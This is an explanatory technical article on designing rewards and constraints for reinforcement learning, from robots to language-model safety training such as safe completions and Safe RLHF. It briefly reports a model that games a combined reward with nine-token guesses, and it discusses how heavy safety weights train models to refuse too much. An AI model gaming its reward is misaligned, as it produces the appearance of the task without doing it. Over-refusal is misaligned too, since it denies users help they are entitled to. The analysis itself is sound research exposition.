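An agent trained with CaT can still trade violations for reward when their termination probability is capped below 1. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), which used CaT to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, explains that the best policy will break such a constraint whenever the extra reward exceeds the reward it expects to lose through termination. The paper describes these constraints as strong preferences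 rather than guarantees. And because δ depends only on the worst violation at each step, smaller violations at the same step add no penalty.

They also found that termination weakens penalties, because CaT multiplies the whole current reward, including any penalty, by 1 − δ. With δ = 0.25, a penalty of 10 for wasting power shrinks to 7.5, and with δ = 1 it disappears. Per-step multipliers have the same sign problem. The researchers replaced their penalties with non-negative rewards for good behaviour, which shrink during a violation as they should. The trained robot spent up to ten times less time violating the soft constraints than a robot trained without constraints, and it never violated a hard one.

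Another weakness comes from measuring each excess against the recent maximum. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to approach a tumbling piece of debris, grip it and stop its rotation. While gripping, the spacecraft should drift no faster than 0.01 metres per second, but it has to approach at about 0.1. If the limit applies throughout, the approach sets the recent maximum excess at about 0.09. An excess of 0.01 during the grip then looks minor, and with a cap of 0.25 it gives a δ of only about 0.03.

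The researchers split the constraint into a loose limit that always applied and a tight one that applied only during contact. The tight limit had its own recent maximum, so the same excess now gave a δ of about 0.5, half of which came from doubling the cap. The spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials and never collided with the debris. It exceeded the tight speed limit in 1.43% of steps.

### What survival methods maximise

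*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows which constrained problem these methods solve. In the paper's experiments, violations of total size c multiply current and later rewards by e^(−kc), where k sets the strictness. This is the violation factor from the previous section, with m = e^(−k), except that it also applies to later rewards.

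They show that the method corresponds to maximising task reward subject to a minimum probability of survival, where survival means that the process has not terminated by a random time whose distribution depends on γ. Adding a constant η to every reward has the same effect as adding η times the survival probability to the suitably scaled objective. This explains why the bonus made the delivery robot comply at γ = 0.5. It also means that a reward of 1 minus effort already gives the agent an incentive to survive.

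The researchers used such a reward to train simulated humans to walk, with limits on speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. On a body with 90 muscles, 62.9% of the walking cycle fell within the normal human range, compared with 64.6% for an earlier specialised method. The new method reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

However, a survival probability is a poor substitute for a limit on total violations. With k = 0.2, five violations of size 1 leave 37% of the future reward. Twenty leave 2%, so the agent then has little reward left to lose by committing more. Milosevic and colleagues prove that total violations can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. In a driving task with a violation budget, one of their agents either exceeded the budget or earned very little, depending on k.

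### A reward and a multiplier for every event

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a formula that covers both penalties and termination. Let u be the value of a sequence of events. If event e comes first and the sequence τ follows, then

u(e followed by τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) · u(τ)

Every event has a reward r(e) and a multiplier Γ(e) on the value of everything after it. An event is terminal exactly when its multiplier is zero. If the robot takes the road, goes through the courtyard the next day and does no work after that, the value at γ = 0.9 is 10 + 0.9 × (24 + 0) = 31.6.

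| Method | r(e) | Γ(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | R − λc | γ |
| Multiplier on each step | sR | γ |
| Certain termination after a violation | R | 0 |
| CaT | (1 − δ)R | γ(1 − δ) |

The formula follows from standard axioms of rational choice and the assumption that an event either leaves the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between them all. This assumption, called memorylessness, rules out negative multipliers because they would reverse the ranking. The full theorem also covers ranked lists of rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues obtain the ordinary fixed discount factor by replacing memorylessness with a stronger assumption about timing.

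Even multiplying rewards together over time can fit this form. *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (Yao and Sun, 2020) shows that such products can approximate ordinary sums as closely as one likes. If each reward R becomes e^(κR) and κ is tiny, the product is close to 1 plus κ times the sum of the rewards.

Multiplying the whole episode's total reward by a compliance score breaks memorylessness. Suppose the road is closed and the robot can stay at home, which earns nothing, or cross the lawn, which earns 14 but multiplies the total by m = 0.5. If it has earned nothing so far, crossing gives a total of 7 instead of 0. If it has already earned 100, crossing reduces the total from 100 to 57. The better option depends on past earnings, so the robot needs a record of them to choose correctly.

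## Products and sums in language-model training

Multiplying the total reward is easier for language models than for a robot that needs a record of its past rewards. Developers usually score an answer once, when it is complete, so writing the answer is effectively one decision with one reward, like the delivery robot's choice of a plan for the day.

### Training on two scores

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If this process is treated as an MDP, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, other programs score them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

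The helpfulness score often comes from a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons which of two answers people prefer. The compliance judge is usually another language model, which scores the answer against a content policy, the developer's written rules on subjects such as weapons, hate speech and self-harm. The designer then has to combine the two scores into one reward.

### Safe completions

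OpenAI multiplied them when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for each answer as

r = h · s

Here h is helpfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, and s is the compliance score. Borderline or minor violations get an s between 0 and 1.

OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to answer or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the same request sounded slightly more suspicious. The new reward depends on what the answer contains, so a model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details.

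Suppose a user asks a question that the policy allows the model to answer only in general terms. The table uses invented scores to compare three possible answers under the product and three weighted sums of the form w · s + (1 − w) · h.

| Answer | h | s | Product | Sum, w = 0.2 | Sum, w = 0.5 | Sum, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
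| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The product and two of the sums put safe partial help first. A sum puts the unsafe answer first only if w is below 0.286. A designer can therefore get the right ranking with a sum, just as adding a penalty kept the delivery robot on the road.

The rewards differ more when the model can't be sure how the judge will score its answer. Suppose an attempt at partial help has some chance of going too far and receiving s = 0. With w = 0.9, refusing is better once that chance exceeds about 6%, so a heavy weight on safety can produce a model that refuses too much. With w = 0.5 the threshold is 50%, and with the product it is 83%. The product therefore encourages the model to keep trying, just as a multiplier kept the robot working when it might clip a lawn. But a model that tries to help despite an 80% chance of a serious violation is much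 more worrying than a robot that might damage some grass. The product also can't fall below zero, so a definite but modest violation gets the same reward as a catastrophic one.

If a request has no safe answer, a plain product can end in a tie, as it did for the robot when the road was closed and m was 0. An unhelpful refusal and a harmful answer both receive zero. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting indirect help, so a refusal can earn a high h if it includes an explanation and useful, safe alternatives.

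### What the safe-completion experiments compared

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse or comply, and the other learned safe completion. The researchers gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampled four answers to each prompt, and had a reasoning model grade them. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

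Human reviewers then compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged safety for themselves, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

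On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of those from o3. Those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so safe completion may account for only part of the gap. The matched pair also showed a shift towards milder failures.

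This study compared safe completion with refusal training, so it did not test whether a product works better than a sum. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning began, including examples of partial help. A weighted sum of the same two scores might have worked just as well.

### Sums designed for safety

An earlier OpenAI method added the scores. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of rule scores:

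R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the scores φ are probabilities, estimated by a language model, that a simple statement about the answer is true. For example, one statement is that the answer contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's morals. A computer fits the weights to sets of four answers whose correct ranking follows from the rules. For a better answer a and a worse answer b, it minimises

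max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model scores a harmful answer 3 points above a refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 4. The procedure automates the earlier rule that a penalty should exceed what the agent gains from a violation. It takes a few minutes on a laptop, whereas the Pac-Man researchers needed a hundred search trials to find their penalties. However, the weights fit one helpfulness model and one sample of answers, and the trained model may later find a violation that gains it more reward.

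Team members who knew the policy well rated answers from three models:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based rewards removed more than half of the unsafe answers and caused few extra refusals. The experiment compared sources of feedback rather than ways of combining scores, but it shows that a sum with well-chosen weights can avoid constant refusals.

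Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, keep the sum but bend one of its terms. Their Inada transformation takes its name from conditions that economists place on utility functions: the first slice of bread matters enormously to a starving person, and each further slice matters less. With the settings they chose, a harmlessness score x becomes

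f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is above 0, and f(x) = 2x otherwise

and the reward is helpfulness plus f(x). Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 on both. A plain sum gives both answers 2. After the transformation, the first gets 5 − 6 = −1 and the second gets 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. It is still a sum, so enough helpfulness can outweigh harm. The first answer would be ahead again if its helpfulness rose to 8.

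The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with each reward and asked a larger one to compare the answers. With ties excluded, the larger model judged the answers trained with the transformed reward less harmful in 75% of comparisons and more helpful in 52%. When the researchers removed the double penalty for harmful answers, the model became evasive and much less helpful. Removing the logarithm made little difference. The plain sum gave both scores equal weight, while the researchers searched for the transformation's settings, so a plain sum with tuned weights might have closed some of the gap.

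Other designs use different rewards for different prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) scores answers to harmful prompts on safety and answers to harmless ones on helpfulness, then multiplies the score by 1 if the answer has the required format and by 0 if it doesn't. In early runs with only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the model learned to refuse even harmless requests. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for refusing harmful prompts and subtracts one for refusing harmless ones. Answers to harmless prompts can also earn a bonus for above-average helpfulness. These designs avoid trading safety against helpfulness within a single answer, but someone has to sort the prompts first, which is difficult for the dual-use questions that safe completion is meant to handle.

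*RAPO* (2026) adds a score of −1, 0 or 1 for the model's reasoning about risk to a score of −1 or 1 for its final response. Poor risk reasoning followed by a good response therefore gets the same total, 0, as good risk reasoning followed by a poor response.

### How group normalisation changes the reward

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen. GRPO replaces each answer's reward with its advantage:

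A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Subtracting the mean removes any amount added equally to every reward in the group. If all the answers to a recipe request comply fully, adding s raises each reward by 1 and multiplying by s changes nothing, so h + s and h · s give identical advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any positive multiplier that the rewards share. If every answer contains the same minor violation and has s = 0.5, the product halves both the rewards and their standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as if the norm did not exist. Under either formula, the model can learn about a norm only from groups in which some answers comply better than others.

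If every answer is a serious violation, the product gives them all a reward of zero. The standard deviation is then also zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* explains, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. With a sum, the rewards still vary with helpfulness, so training makes the most helpful violation more likely. Learning nothing is better than that, but the model still needs to produce a compliant answer occasionally before it can learn to prefer one.

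Normalisation can also turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. Suppose a group contains eight answers to a maths problem, none of them correct, and a designer gives a bonus of 0.1 for short answers. Two of the answers are short. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each short answer has an advantage of about 1.73. With a bonus of 0.001 or 10, it would still be 1.73. A small weight on a side goal therefore has its full effect whenever the answers don't differ on the main goal. Normalisation amplifies noise in the judge's scores in the same way. If seven answers receive a reward of 1 and the eighth receives 0.99, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had received 0.

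### Gating the side reward

The most direct tests of products against sums come from training in which the side goal is brevity. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, wanted models to stop writing unnecessarily long answers. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the task reward R by a length score:

R′ = R · S, where S = 1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

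With α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%. A wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is.

When the researchers added a length term instead, the answers quickly became shorter and the task reward fell at every weight they tried. They explain the difference by working out how far each answer's reward is from the group mean. Let μ stand for a group mean. For the sum R + λS, this distance is

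(R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

and for the product it is

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − Cov(R, S)

where Cov(R, S) is the covariance of the two scores in the group. In the sum, the length term (S − μ_S) always has weight λ, even if the answer is wrong. In the product its weight is R, so length hardly matters until the answer is good.

They also prove that when R is either 0 or 1, the product is the same as a gated sum, which applies the side reward only to answers that pass the main test. If the length score is S = 1 + λP, where P is a penalty of zero or less, both equal R + λP for a correct answer and R for a wrong one.

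- If R = 0, both formulas give 0.
- If R = 1, both give 1 + λP.

A designer with a pass-or-fail test can therefore add the scores and get the same result as multiplying them, as long as answers that fail get no side reward. For safe completion, the test would be compliance and the side reward would be helpfulness. If the judge scored compliance as only 0 or 1, h · s would reward helpfulness only in compliant answers.

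A gate is harder to build when the main score is continuous, because the designer has to choose a pass mark. In the chat experiments, every pass mark the researchers tried gave a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and made answers too short. The product matched GRPO's task reward and still controlled length.

On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a model trained with the product averaged 60.1% correct and used 7,923 tokens per answer. A model trained with ordinary GRPO and no length term averaged 57.1% with 11,079 tokens. The product still has a strength parameter, α, that needs tuning. The researchers used α = 0.33 for mathematics but only 0.00133 for chat. With α = 1, the mathematics model wrote much shorter answers but improved less.

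### When a product also fails

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that multiplying two pass-or-fail scores can fail as badly as adding them. They trained models on hard maths problems with GRPO, using one reward for correctness and another for a side goal. In one setting, the side goal was to answer in fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was deliberately useless and rewarded negative final answers, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows how many test problems each model solved at least once in four attempts.

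| Reward | Short answers, 4B model | Negative answers, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 63.4% | 48.1% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 61.6% | 4.0% |
| Both required | 21.9% | 5.1% | 38.7% |
| Gated bonus | 58.1% | 63.2% | 49.4% |

The "both required" reward is the lower of the two scores, which equals their product when each is 0 or 1. In the short-answer setting, the model trained with this reward learned to give a nine-token guess. Long correct solutions received no reward, so a model that could rarely solve a problem in a few words probably did better by guessing. In the same task, the sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 worked for one model and failed for the other. Neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor adjusting the weight during training made the equally weighted sum work.

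The gated bonus that worked is a product with a floor under the side reward:

R = (correctness) × (1 + side reward) / 2

With a gated bonus, a wrong answer gets 0, a correct one gets 0.5, and a correct one that also meets the side goal gets 1. For a simplified setting with two rewards, Li, Woo and colleagues prove that if the side reward is easier to earn, any formula that treats both rewards alike and gives credit for earning only one will lead the model to pursue the side reward, regardless of how it behaved at first. With the gated bonus, the model learns to pursue the main reward.

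To choose the gate, they train the model briefly on each reward separately and pick the one that changes its behaviour least. This test picked correctness every time. A designer who wants to enforce a norm already knows that compliance should be the gate. The test could also choose wrongly, since a model trained only on safety may quickly start refusing everything, and that large change in behaviour would rule safety out as the gate.

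With compliance as the gate, the formula becomes s(1 + h)/2. For the three sample answers, it gives the refusal 0.55 and safe partial help 0.8, the same as the equal sum, but gives the unsafe answer 0 instead of 0.5. A refusal now always earns at least 0.5, so it beats a serious violation even when it provides no help. Refusing becomes better than attempting partial help once the chance of a serious violation exceeds 31%, compared with 83% under the plain product. The experiments did not test this version on a safety policy.

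Training on a plain sum of rewards does not always collapse. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), a model received separate rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure, with accuracy weighted most heavily. Adding the rewards before normalisation gave a test accuracy of about 0.52, about the same as normalising each reward separately and higher than the paper's own method, which scored 0.49. With three rewards, however, the plain sum did worse on average and varied much more between runs. A sum may be safer when the side goals are compatible with correct answers, as a required format usually is.

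*SCOPE-RL* combines a correctness gate with a product that has limits on its penalties. A wrong answer gets zero. For a correct one, a language model labels each reasoning step as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error, and the reward is

(share of useful steps) × (one factor for each kind of bad step) × (length factor)

For errors, the factor is 1 − 0.4 × (share of steps that are errors). If a tenth of the steps are errors, the reward falls by 4%. The researchers multiplied the factors instead of adding them because a high score for brevity could offset poor reasoning in a sum. Multiplying also helps with group normalisation, because when every answer in a group is correct, a reward for correctness alone gives no signal, but these factors still give a clear solution a higher reward than a rambling one.

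In their main experiment, average accuracy rose from 55.8% with ordinary GRPO to 66.4%. Nearly all of this gain came from an earlier training stage that gave partial credit for solving sub-questions. Adding the product raised accuracy by only half a percentage point but shortened the average answer from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. The researchers tested the product with individual factors removed but did not compare it with a sum.

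Limits like these suit flaws in reasoning better than violations of a norm. The error factor would be 0.6 even if every step were an error. If a compliance score had the same minimum, a model would gain from any violation that raised its task reward by more than two-thirds.

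## Constraints that limit violations

With a penalty or a multiplier, the designer picks λ or m and finds out after training how many violations the agent commits. With a constraint, the designer picks the number of violations, and the training algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most within that limit:

maximise E[G] subject to E[c] ≤ d

An MDP with a limit of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It extends an ordinary MDP with a cost function, which here counts violations, and the violation budget d. A policy is feasible if its expected violations stay within the budget. If there are several norms, each can have its own count and budget, and a feasible policy must stay within every budget.

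### The delivery robot with a budget

Suppose the delivery robot may commit one violation a day on average, so d = 1. If it has to stick to one plan, the lawn is best and earns 14. The mixture of road and courtyard from the section on penalties earns more. If the robot goes through the courtyard with probability p and takes the road otherwise, it averages 3p violations a day and earns 10 + 14p. The highest p within the limit is 1/3, which gives average earnings of 14.67.

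| d | Best policy | Average earnings | Best single plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Road every day | 10 | Road, 10 |
| 0.5 | Courtyard one day in six, otherwise road | 12.33 | Road, 10 |
| 1 | Courtyard one day in three, otherwise road | 14.67 | Lawn, 14 |
| 2 | Courtyard two days in three, otherwise road | 19.33 | Lawn, 14 |
| 3 | Courtyard every day | 24 | Courtyard, 24 |

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an MDP with constraints may not have one.

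The robot also uses up its whole budget. Violations below the limit cost it nothing, so it would still commit one a day if the shortcuts earned only a cent more than the road. (A ranked objective that put the norm first would keep it on the road.)

### The Lagrangian and the training loop

Most training algorithms for CMDPs turn the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. They start from the Lagrangian:

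L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[c] − d)

Here λ, which is never negative, is called the Lagrange multiplier. We can see how it enforces the limit by imagining an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can raise λ without limit and push L towards minus infinity. If the policy stays within the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to E[G]. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

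In practice the algorithm works in the opposite order. For a given λ it looks for a policy with a high value of L. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − λc, since λd is the same for every policy. It then compares the policy's violations with the budget and adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c] − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and the penalty for violations grows. When the policy is below the limit, λ falls.

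Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the delivery robot always takes the best plan for the current λ. It goes through the courtyard every day, and each trip adds 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2 to λ. By day 24, λ has reached 4.6.

| Day | λ | Plan | Violations | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.6 | Courtyard | 3 | +0.2 |
| 25 | 4.8 | Road | 0 | −0.1 |
| 26 | 4.7 | Road | 0 | −0.1 |
| 27 | 4.6 | Courtyard | 3 | +0.2 |

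This three-day cycle then repeats for good. The robot averages one violation and 14.67 in earnings a day, exactly the best mixture.

### The duality gap

For any value of λ, the largest Lagrangian value among the robot's plans is an upper bound on what a feasible policy can earn. With d = 1, the plans' Lagrangian values are λ (home), 10 + λ (road), 14 (lawn) and 24 − 2λ (courtyard). The bound is tightest at λ = 14/3, where it equals 14.67. The duality gap is the difference between the tightest bound and the most a feasible policy can earn. The robot's gap is zero because the mixture earns 14.67. If the robot had to stick to one plan, it could earn at most 14, and the gap would be 0.67.

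Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for CMDPs in general, under two conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and some policy must satisfy every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. With d = 1 the road meets it. With d = 0 nothing does, since no policy commits fewer than zero violations, so the theorem does not cover absolute bans. (The gap can still be zero in such a case, as it is for the robot.)

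The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected earnings and expected violations are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any mixture of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy that produces it. A graph of the best possible earnings against the violation budget therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. The lawn policy lies below such a line, so a mixture of other policies earns more with the same expected violations.

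The theorem assumes that the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the network's approximation error. They caution that many networks output only an average action and perhaps its spread. Such a network cannot represent a choice between two distant routes, because the average of the road and the courtyard may pass through a house. The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and the gap is no longer zero.

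### Why the right penalty may still not be enough

Paternain and colleagues conclude that budgets and penalty weights trace out the same Pareto front. Even so, a designer who knew the right λ could not rely on fixing it and training as usual. At λ = 14/3, as before, the road, the courtyard and every mixture of them tie, so the penalty does not determine the proportions. The theorem guarantees that the best constrained policy is optimal at the right λ, but policies that break the limit may be equally optimal there.

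*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example of this problem, in which an agent moves between a central region and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. From the centre it must move outwards, and from an outer region it can stay or return. Choosing between the available moves by coin flip solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

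Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step in the centre and fixed rewards of w₁ and w₂ for each step in the first and second outer regions. If w₁ and w₂ are both below 1, the agent spends as much time in the centre as it can, which is half. If w₁ is above 1 and larger than w₂, the agent goes to the first outer region and never leaves. The coin-flipping policy is optimal only if w₁ = w₂ = 1, and in that case every policy is optimal.

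The training loop gets round this by switching between policies, but stopping the loop leaves the agent with only one of them. The delivery robot would always take the road if training stopped on day 25, and always go through the courtyard if it stopped on day 27. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the multiplier λ as an input, and they keep updating λ after training so that it records how far the agent has strayed from its limits. In a test that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs met every requirement. Another option is to pick at random from the policies that the loop produced, but this means storing many neural networks.

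None of this is necessary when a single policy is best at the right λ. For a delivery robot that must never commit a violation, any fixed penalty above 4.67 gives the same behaviour as the constraint.

### Averages, single days and probabilities

A limit on the average still allows three violations in a single day. If that is unacceptable, the designer can write the limit differently:

| Limit | Best policy | Average earnings | Average violations |
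|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 on average | Courtyard one day in three, otherwise road | 14.67 | 1 |
| At most 1 every day | Lawn every day | 14 | 1 |
| At most 1 on 90% of days | Courtyard one day in ten, otherwise lawn | 15 | 1.2 |
| None on 90% of days | Courtyard one day in ten, otherwise road | 11.4 | 0.3 |

Only the second limit rules out the courtyard. A limit on probability counts every bad day the same, however bad it is, so the robot collects as much reward as it can on its bad days.

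The same framework can limit the probability of a violation. The designer replaces the violation count with a value of 1 if an episode breaks the rule and 0 if it does not, so the average is the probability that an episode breaks the rule. Paternain and colleagues used such a limit in a small navigation task with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The agent learned to take the longer route, although the shortest one crossed the unsafe bridge.

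A limit can also apply to each state separately, so that safe behaviour in one state cannot offset risk in another. A neural network then has to supply a different multiplier for each state instead of a single λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stable training of such networks as an open challenge and proposes its own method.

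### Roy and colleagues' hand-tuned weights

Roy and colleagues worked with the video game company Ubisoft, which wanted computer-controlled characters that move naturally. According to Ubisoft, an agent trained only to reach its goal jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view from side to side.

The researchers first tried ordinary penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tested every combination of seven weights for each requirement, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

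| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Each requirement was then written as a constraint, with a cost of 1 for every step in which the restricted behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise. The limit was therefore the maximum share of steps in which the behaviour could occur. When the five requirements were imposed one at a time, the agent learned to respect each of them. When all five were imposed together, it still respected them but stopped reaching the goal, because it had found a safe routine that it could not improve without temporarily breaking a rule.

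To get the agent moving again, Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, requiring it to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short of this target, the constraint's multiplier also increased the weight on the main reward. The agent then learned to do the task while satisfying all five requirements. In a larger world with buildings and uneven ground, the method worked with four requirements after up to 50 million steps.

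They also found that an impossible constraint can make training fail. When they required the agent never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. They fixed this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always added up to 1.

None of the 343 penalty runs worked, but the comparison is not quite even. Each penalty run lasted 3 million steps, against 10 million for the runs with five constraints, and a finer search might have found weights that worked. The basic Lagrangian method also failed on the full task until the researchers added the constraint on success. Their evidence is strongest on how many runs it takes to search for penalty weights, since each new requirement multiplied that number by seven.

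### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the same loop to a language model. Crowdworkers compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

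"Safe RLHF" first defines the limit as a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Since this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the paper replaces it with a limit on the average cost, with an adjustable margin. This limit is much weaker because harmless answers have negative costs, so three answers with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of 6.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also brought new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

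A separate experiment compared the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred Safe RLHF's answers. The zero-gap theorem suggests that some fixed weight should in principle offer much the same compromise, so the advantage may arise during training, when a multiplier can be high while the model is harmful and fall once it is safe.

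*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for multimodal models, uses the same alternating updates. It divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates.

### Limits with high confidence

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, and a model that looks safe on the sample may exceed the limit in general. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this in two steps. During training they use a deliberately pessimistic limit:

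(average cost) + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

K depends on the confidence the designer wants, and τ is the threshold. After training, the algorithm tests the model's safety on prompts held out from training. It computes an upper bound on the true average cost and returns the model only if this bound is within the threshold. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

Suppose the threshold is 0, the test uses 4,000 answers, their costs have a standard deviation of 5, and the designer wants 90% confidence. The upper bound is then about 0.1 above the measured average. A model with a measured average of −0.2 passes, but one with −0.05 fails because its upper bound is above the threshold.

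In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the new method never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. In another experiment, with one run for each of five thresholds, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and judged the new method's more harmless in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%. It also judged them more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%, which is more surprising because the new method trains under a stricter limit.

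The 90% confidence applies to the average cost, so a model that passes can still give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The guarantee also relies on the cost model's scores and assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but people trying to provoke harmful answers will send different ones. A later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

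### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues, whose objections to fixed penalties came up earlier, tested the Lagrangian method on the same problems. In the classification task with a 70% target, none of their 20 penalty weights had hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for λ, 15 did. The resulting classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the feasible fixed-penalty classifier closest to the target. Each run took about 5% longer. They argue that an algorithm with a badly chosen step size is still solving the right problem, though poorly, while a badly chosen penalty makes it solve the wrong one.

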